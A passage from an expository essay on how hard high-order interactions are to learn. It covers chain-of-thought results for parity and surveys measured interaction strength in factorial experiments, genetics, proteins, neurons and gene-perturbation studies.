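Knowing the structure also helps. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, combine neighbouring inputs first. Poggio and colleagues attribute the advantage of such networks to this restriction rather than to the better-known practice of applying the same weights everywhere in the image. The proof by Ren and colleagues assumes that the learner knows how many symbols form a group and where each group begins, and they leave open the case where the tree is unknown. But knowing the structure can't replace the missing signal, since the networks that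 failed on Cagnetta and colleagues' uncorrelated strings had the right connections from the start.

### Teaching the steps

A teacher who reveals the intermediate results can make even parity easy. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) gives an example with five switches set to 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and a lamp that follows the parity of the first, second and fourth. Without help, the learner would see only the final answer, 0, but the teacher also shows it the running results, which are 0 after the first switch and 1 after the second. In language models, such written-out steps are called a chain of thought.

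A learner that sees only the final parity of 20 switches out of 100 has 5.4 × 10²⁰ possible sets of switches to consider. If it also sees the running parity after each relevant switch, it can find the switches one at a time. That takes at most 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 comparisons, and 20 observations are almost certainly enough.

Revealing even one step makes the pattern easier to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) points out that revealing one bit of a three-bit parity leaves a two-bit parity. By the rates reported earlier for gradient descent, this reduces the number of examples needed from about *n*² to about *n*, or from about 10,000 to about 100 for a hundred switches.

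*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) considers networks trained by gradient descent to learn the parity of some of the switches. It proves that a polynomial number of slightly inaccurate gradients is not enough without intermediate results, but that a transformer learns the parity efficiently with them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) adds a guarantee for the parity of all the switches, and this guarantee is much better with intermediate steps than without.

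Intermediate results also limit the damage from noise. If every step in a chain of 100 is wrong 1% of the time, the errors accumulate and the final answer is right only 57% of the time, but each step still agrees with the one before it 99% of the time. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) uses noisy chains like this as an example of a rule that becomes tractable when the learner sees the steps, though researchers believe it is hard to learn from final answers.

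The learner may not always need the steps. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a network first writes out every intermediate result, and the trainers remove these results one at a time until the network computes the parity directly. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) never labels the steps. Training begins with examples in which only the first switch varies and the others stay up. Each later stage lets one more switch vary. A switch that is up counts as +1 and doesn't change the product, so the lamp shows the parity of the switches that vary. The network stores that result and combines it with the next switch. This works only if someone can choose the examples, much as the experiments described earlier worked only for a learner who could flip the switches.

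In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) argues that people provide this kind of help all the time. In his model, every example has many labels, and each complex label is a simple function of simpler ones. A picture of a car might also have labels for wheels, windows and dark areas. He proves that a deep network trained one layer at a time can learn all the labels efficiently without being told which are the simple ones. The hierarchy can be deep enough to include any calculation of moderate size, even a cryptographic function that would probably be impossible to learn from its final output alone.

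Daniely also considers a teacher who only partly understands their own thinking. He models the teacher's brain as a circuit and each label as a majority vote among randomly chosen parts of it. The problem again becomes learnable with enough of these labels. He suggests that the internet supplied such labels on a huge scale, which may help explain the success of language models. The suggestion is plausible but goes well beyond the proof, which requires a complete list of labels for every example. Daniely acknowledges that real examples usually have only one label. How much intermediate information a learner needs is one of the main open questions that Danhofer and colleagues list.

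## How much interaction has been measured in real systems

Layered rules are easier to learn when their intermediate steps leave signals in the data, and we can only learn how often this happens in real systems by measuring. Researchers have measured interactions in engineering, genetics, proteins, neurons and cells, and many found that main effects and pairwise interactions account for most of the variation. Much of the evidence is compatible with both a low-order reading, in which most of the world really is that simple, and a hidden-interaction reading, in which high-order patterns are common but researchers miss them or mistake them for noise or simpler effects.

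### Factorial experiments

A full factorial experiment tries every combination of settings of its variables, so it provides data on every possible interaction among them. Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006), in *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, collected 46 published experiments of this kind, with 113 measured responses. They counted an effect as active if it stood out from the noise. The last two columns of the table show how many active effects their rates would imply for experiments with four and ten variables:

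| Order | Share active | Active effects with 4 variables | Active effects with 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 41% | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Pairs | 11% | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Triples | 6.8% | 0.3 | 8.2 |
| Four-way terms | 2.8% | 0.03 | 5.9 |

(The percentages come from the article's table. Its running text gives somewhat lower ones.)

Statisticians had already described three regularities in such data. Effect sparsity means only a minority of the possible effects are active. Hierarchy means main effects tend to matter more than two-way interactions, and two-way interactions more than three-way ones. Heredity means an interaction is more likely between variables that have main effects. The 113 responses showed all three, and heredity was especially strong. A two-way interaction was active 33% of the time when both variables had active main effects, but only 0.48% of the time when neither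 did.

Heredity gives a learner intermediate steps like those in staircase rules. Suppose 8 of 20 variables have active main effects. The learner can test the 28 pairs among those eight and expect to find about nine active interactions. The 66 pairs among the other twelve would contain only 0.3 on average. Exclusive-or rules therefore seem to be rare in these experiments.

As variables are added, the number of possible combinations grows faster than the share of active ones falls, so active interactions can be numerous even when they are sparse. If the same rates held with ten variables, active interactions would outnumber active main effects by more than four to one. Few experimenters would notice, because a full factorial experiment on ten variables takes at least 1,024 runs.

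*System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, Li's doctoral thesis on the same data, describes a fourth regularity. When engineers use the main effects to raise the response, most active pair interactions raise it further, but the interactions generally counteract attempts to lower it. Variables that multiply one another would produce this pattern, so some of these interactions might disappear if the engineers took the logarithm of the response.

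Some features of the experiments make simple results more likely. Engineers tend to select variables they already expect to matter, which raises the share of active main effects. This also tends to exclude variables that matter only in combination, because these would have looked useless in earlier trials. Engineers often vary each setting over a small range, where most smooth responses look like straight lines, and they may choose a scale on which effects add together.

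An experiment that tries each combination only once also provides no separate measure of noise, so analysts usually estimate the noise from the smaller effects, assuming that most of these are really zero. If the response depended on hundreds of small interactions, this method would treat nearly all of them as noise.

### Why genetic variation looks additive

Geneticists call interaction between genes epistasis, and they have argued for a century about how much of it there is. Hill, Goddard and Visscher concluded in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (2008) that the separate effects of genetic variants typically account for more than half of the genetic variance in a trait, and often for nearly all of it.

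This does not show that genes act separately, because rare variants make almost any rule look additive. Suppose a trait is the exclusive-or of two independent variants. The share of its variance that main effects account for depends on how common the variants are:

| Share of people with each variant | Main effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 78% | 22% |
| 1% | 98% | 2% |

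When both variants are rare, almost nobody has both, so the trait nearly always appears in people who have either one, and the rule behaves like a sum. Huang and Mackay (2016) state the general conclusion in the title of their paper, *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*. Breeders can still use the additive rule to predict traits in the same population, but it can't be used to find out what happens to people with both variants.

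Experiments that deliberately create mutations avoid part of this problem. *Genotype to phenotype mapping and the fitness landscape* (2012) analysed the *lac* promoter, a stretch of bacterial DNA that controls the genes for digesting lactose. Epistasis accounted for about 7% of the explainable variance, and for about 15% within the sites where proteins attach to the DNA. The study contrasts this with work on HIV and on proteins that found considerably more epistasis. According to the study, an ideal experiment would sample the possible sequences much more uniformly, so these percentages could change with better coverage.

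Interactions can also appear where none exist. In 2014, Hemani and colleagues searched for pairs of variants that jointly affect how active a gene is in human blood. About half a million variants form more than 100 billion pairs. They reported 501 significant pairs and replicated 30 of them in other groups of people. But that same year, Wood and colleagues used more complete genetic data to show that single variants missing from the original study could explain the apparent interactions. Hemani and colleagues retracted their paper in 2021.

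For example, suppose that variant Z raises a gene's activity, that no other variant affects it, and that a study records variants A and B but not Z. If Z occurs only in people who have both A and B, the gene will be unusually active only in people with that combination. The data will then show an interaction between A and B, although the only real effect is the main effect of Z. Replicating the result in another population doesn't rule this out, because that population may have inherited the same association between the three variants.

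### How simple are proteins?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, with 20 common kinds possible at each position, or site. Biologists can make thousands of versions that differ at a few sites and measure how well each one works. These experiments come closest to measuring every combination of variables in a natural system, but researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from them. Some reported extensive high-order interactions, while others found that these account for less than 10% of the variance.

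Park, Metzger and Thornton reanalysed 20 such data sets in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (2024). Their model adds up the average effects of single amino acids and of pairs, then passes the total through an S-shaped curve. The curve is needed because an instrument can only measure values within a limited range. This model explained a median of 96% of the variance and more than 92% in every data set. High-order interactions strongly affected only a tiny fraction of the protein versions.

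They argue that part of the earlier disagreement comes from measuring every mutation against one reference protein, usually the natural one. Suppose a protein works only if two sites both have the right amino acid, which is an AND rule. If the reference has neither, changing either site alone does nothing, so the single effects explain none of the variation. If it has one, they explain 33%, and if it has both, 67%. Averaging each site's effect over all four versions of the protein gives 67% and needs no reference.

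Measuring effects against a reference also magnifies measurement error. A single effect is the difference between two measurements, but a five-way interaction combines 32, so its random error is four times as large. In a simulation by Park and colleagues, these errors made high-order interactions look much more important than they were.

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) disputed this analysis in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. *Response to “Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple”* reports their claim that Park's method is equivalent to fitting a reference-based model by regression, and rejects it. The critics have a point about prediction, because the two methods make the same predictions if both include all terms up to the same order and fit them to the same data by least squares. In the AND example, regression explains 67% of the variance whichever protein is the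 reference. The methods differ in what the individual terms mean and in how badly noise affects terms calculated directly from a few measurements, but neither difference changes how much of the variance a low-order rule can explain.

The S-shaped curve matters more for interpreting the interactions as low-order. As with majority, passing a sum through a curve can produce interactions of every order on the measured scale. *Protein design using structure-based residue preferences* (2024) used a curve with no interaction terms and still explained 78–95% of the mutant effects in several data sets. A learner who thinks to add a curve therefore has a much easier task than one who models the raw measurements.

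Low-order rules can still have many terms. In *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* (2024), main effects and pairs predicted the function of a reconstructed ancient protein well, and triples added very little. But almost every possible amino acid at every site contributed, whereas Park and colleagues found that a tiny fraction of the amino acids and interactions accounted for 90% of the variance. The transcription factor study didn't measure four-way interactions. It argues that they are unlikely to matter much, because effects shrank as the order rose and each four-way term would have to be much larger than the average triple to make a difference. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that effects keep shrinking beyond triples.

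### Groups of neurons

In a short time window, a neuron either fires or stays silent, so a group of neurons resembles a row of switches. The pattern to detect is how often each combination of firing and silence occurs. Researchers often describe this pattern with a pairwise maximum-entropy model, which matches how often each neuron fires and how often each pair fires together, and is otherwise as random as possible.

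Schneidman, Berry and colleagues, in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), recorded 40 cells from a salamander's retina as it responded to films of natural scenes, and studied many groups of ten cells. In one group, a pattern in which five particular cells fired together occurred about once a minute, although a model that treated the cells as independent predicted it once in three years. A model that included only interactions between pairs of cells captured about 90% of the total correlation with 55 adjustable numbers, while an unrestricted model would need 1,023. Results were similar for guinea pig retinas and for cortical neurons grown in a dish.

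Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009) showed in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems* that small groups of rarely firing cells would give such a result whatever the true pattern. Let *p* be the average chance that a cell fires in one time window, and *N* the number of cells. When *Np* is much less than 1, the error of an independent model comes mainly from pairs of cells and grows roughly as (*Np*)², while the error of a pairwise model comes mainly from triples and grows roughly as (*Np*)³. The ratio of the pairwise model's error to the independent model's is therefore roughly proportional to *Np*, which is small by assumption.

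If ten independent cells each fire in 2% of windows, exactly two fire together in about 1.5% of windows, but three or more do so in only 0.09%, so few windows can reveal interactions among triples. In Schneidman and colleagues' recordings, cells fired 0.3 to 4.5 times a second and each window lasted a fiftieth of a second, so *Np*, the average number of cells firing per window, was between 0.06 and 0.9 for ten cells. The retina might still follow a pairwise rule, but groups of ten cells are weak evidence for it.

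Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi (2024), in *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models*, tested larger groups of cells using recordings from rats' brains. They scored the pairwise model on a scale from 0 (no better than treating the cells as independent) to 1 (a perfect description). The score was close to 1 for the smallest groups, about 0.6 for groups of 20, and about 0.2 for groups of 40, where it levelled off.

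The decline up to 20 cells is convincing, but the lower scores for larger groups may partly reflect a shortage of data. Olsen and colleagues estimated the true pattern from about 450,000 observations, and an entropy calculated from the frequencies of that many observations can't exceed 18.8 bits. A hundred independent cells firing at the average rate for visual cortex would have an entropy of about 50 bits. The measured entropy stopped rising at around 40 cells, as expected if it had reached this limit, and underestimating the entropy makes the pairwise model look worse. Olsen and colleagues report that the limited data did not substantially affect their results, but the score for a hundred cells is probably less reliable than the one for twenty.

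Other evidence for interactions beyond pairs does not rely on that score. *Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models* (2017) found that, with enough cells, pairwise models predict a state in which up to 90% of the population is active at once, but no such state appeared in the recordings. *Higher-order interactions renormalize the thermodynamic signature of neural population codes* (2026) cites evidence that describing about 100 retinal cells responding to natural scenes also requires higher-order terms.

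The widest survey so far is *Curved geometry of collective neural activity across the mouse brain* (Morales, Marchal and Shimazaki, 2026). It used groups of 30 neurons from 39 regions of the mouse brain to compare how strongly triples of cells fired together with what a pairwise model predicts. Triple firing was typically weaker than predicted in 37 regions, but the difference was statistically significant in only 10 after correction for multiple tests. Across all 2,271 groups, 87% fell below the prediction.

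Morales and colleagues also show that a pairwise model can fit closely even when the true rule has interactions of every order. They added one number to the pairwise model, a curvature that generates interactions of every order, and simulated neurons that followed the new model. Refitting the ordinary pairwise terms absorbed all but 0.4–2.3% of the information about the curvature.

The result also depended on the length of the time window. The number of regions where triple firing was typically below the prediction rose from 16 with 5-millisecond windows to 33 with 10, 37 with 20 and 38 with 40. Shorter windows contain fewer coincidences, as in Roudi and colleagues' argument. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) concludes that the mechanism and the scale of observation together determine whether a low-order model is adequate.

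### What a single neuron does with its inputs

A neuron's response to its inputs is closer to the box of switches, since there is one outcome to predict. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, predicted whether a neuron fires from a weighted sum of other neurons' activity, converted to a probability by an S-shaped curve. The model has no interaction terms, so it would explain nothing about a neuron that computed an exclusive-or of two independent, evenly balanced inputs. For the typical neuron among 1,485 in a mouse's hippocampus, the best single input explained 17% of the variability, 15 inputs explained half, and 214 explained over 90%. In mouse visual cortex, 108 inputs out of more than 11,000 explained 91%. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, five inputs explained 62%.

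Real inputs are neither independent nor evenly balanced. Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models*, argue that Lynn's results show that additive models predict well, but not that neurons add up their inputs. Since most neurons are silent most of the time, an exclusive-or can pass for a sum, as with rare genetic variants. Correlated inputs make this worse. If a neuron responds to the product of two inputs' deviations from their averages, the overlap between that product and either input alone is

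(1 − 2*p*) × covariance of the two inputs

where *p* is how often that input is active. The overlap vanishes if the input is active half the time or if the inputs are uncorrelated. For rarely active inputs, it almost equals their covariance.

Safaai and Sabatini simulated neurons that responded only to interactions. An additive model captured none of the predictable information when the inputs were independent, but about 84% when the correlation setting was 0.9. A model with interaction terms still predicted new data better, so someone who looked for the interactions could detect them.

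They also propose a test for this problem. Taking a few inputs at a time, they estimate how often the neuron fires for each combination. They then keep those firing rates fixed but weight every combination equally instead of by how often it occurred. In an artificial example, this lowered an additive model's score for an exclusive-or from 0.86 to zero, while a truly additive response kept a high score. The bias can also make a response look less additive than it is, as happened with an AND rule when observations mostly missed the combination that produced a strong response.

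In recordings from the hippocampus, about half of the cases that had looked additive changed substantially under equal weighting. Safaai and Sabatini had picked cases where an additive model did especially well, so this fraction doesn't estimate how many neurons use interactions. However, the effect remained when they chose the inputs without regard to the output. Lynn's models may still be the best tool for predicting a mouse's neurons under similar conditions. The hidden interactions would matter if conditions changed and rare combinations became common.

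### Activating two genes at once

Cell biologists can now increase the activity of chosen genes and measure how thousands of others respond. They want to predict the effect of changing two genes at once, because there are too many pairs to test. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) introduced a neural network to make these predictions and reported that it outperformed the alternatives.

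In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven deep-learning models, including GEARS. Five were foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on data from many cells and then adapt to particular tasks. The data covered changes to 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells. The researchers trained the models on all the single-gene changes and half the pairs, then tested them on the remaining pairs. They compared the models with an additive baseline, which predicts a pair's effect by adding the changes that each member causes in the logarithm of a gene's activity. If one change doubles a gene's activity and another triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold increase. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than this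 baseline.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared observed changes with additive predictions for 1,000 responding genes under each of the 124 pairs and found 5,035 clear interactions, or 4% of the 124,000 cases. In most of these, the combined change was smaller than the sum of the separate changes. When the two separate changes had the same direction, the combined change never had the opposite one. None of the deep models identified interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change.

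The low rate of interactions supports the low-order reading, but it may have missed small interactions. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues estimated the spread of non-interactions from the large central peak in the data, so they counted any small interactions in that peak as noise. The failure of the deep models is weaker evidence, because they trained on only 62 of the 4,950 pairs that a hundred genes form, or about 1.3%. With so few examples, a model could easily do worse than the additive rule even if interactions were common.

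Simple methods have mostly done well in other tests too. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report that a simple baseline beat the best deep models. *Systema* (2025) reports that averages performed about as well as three established methods, including GEARS, on ten data sets, some of which included combined changes. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (July 2026) adds four more data sets, but these cover only single stimuli, so they provide no evidence about interactions.

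*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that several newer benchmarks have found measures on which foundation models do better, and judges that "the jury is still out". Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also point out that they used only four data sets, all from cancer cell lines. In their tests on genes that were not altered in the training data, the most accurate method was a linear model that had learned from earlier experiments on altered genes. This suggests that data from such experiments helped more than a flexible model did.

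### Evidence that can separate the two readings

The number of statistically significant interactions is a poor guide to how much interaction a system has, because ordinary studies have little power to detect individual interactions. Ten on/off switches have 968 interaction terms involving three or more switches. If each term explained 0.02% of the variance, hardly any would be significant on their own, but together they would explain about a fifth of it.

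Measuring every combination of variables equally often can reveal how much high-order interactions contribute in total. The squared coefficients of all the terms then add up to the total variance, so any variance the low-order terms do not explain must come from high-order interactions or noise. Measuring each combination twice gives an estimate of the noise. If 98% of the variance is repeatable and a model with pairs explains 96%, high-order interactions can account for only about 2%, no matter how many there are or how small each one is. If the same model explains only 60%, the missing 38% is real structure that it cannot represent.

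The protein experiments come nearest to this standard, and they suggest that interactions are mostly low-order at the sites biologists chose to vary. But four sites with 20 possible amino acids each give 160,000 versions, and ten sites give about 10 trillion. Complete data therefore can't be collected for the larger systems, where very high-order interactions would have the most room to occur. Simon's worry that the systems people can study may not be typical also applies here, because these small systems were chosen for being testable.

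For larger systems, researchers can test whether a simple rule still works when conditions change. An additive rule should keep working when rare combinations become common if the system is really additive, but it should fail if the system is an exclusive-or that only looked additive. Weighting the combinations equally imitates such a change, but it can't supply information about combinations that never occurred. For example, if a third input is active exactly when two others are both active, passive observation can't distinguish its effect from an interaction between them.

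Pérez-Reche (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, a review of many fields. An unrecorded shared influence can produce high-order statistical dependence among variables that do not interact, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Observations therefore cannot identify the mechanism without further assumptions, recordings frequent enough to follow the changes, or interventions.

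Another way to test for strong high-order interactions is to fit a model to single and double mutants and use it to predict how proteins with many mutations will behave, which researchers can then check by making and measuring them. Good predictions would be evidence against strong high-order interactions among those mutations. According to a commentary on preLights, a recent method called MULTI-evolve works this way, and its developers claim it learns interactions in many kinds of protein, but they did not provide a straightforward comparison with an additive model. Without that comparison, the method's success could mean either that it learned the interactions or that they hardly mattered.
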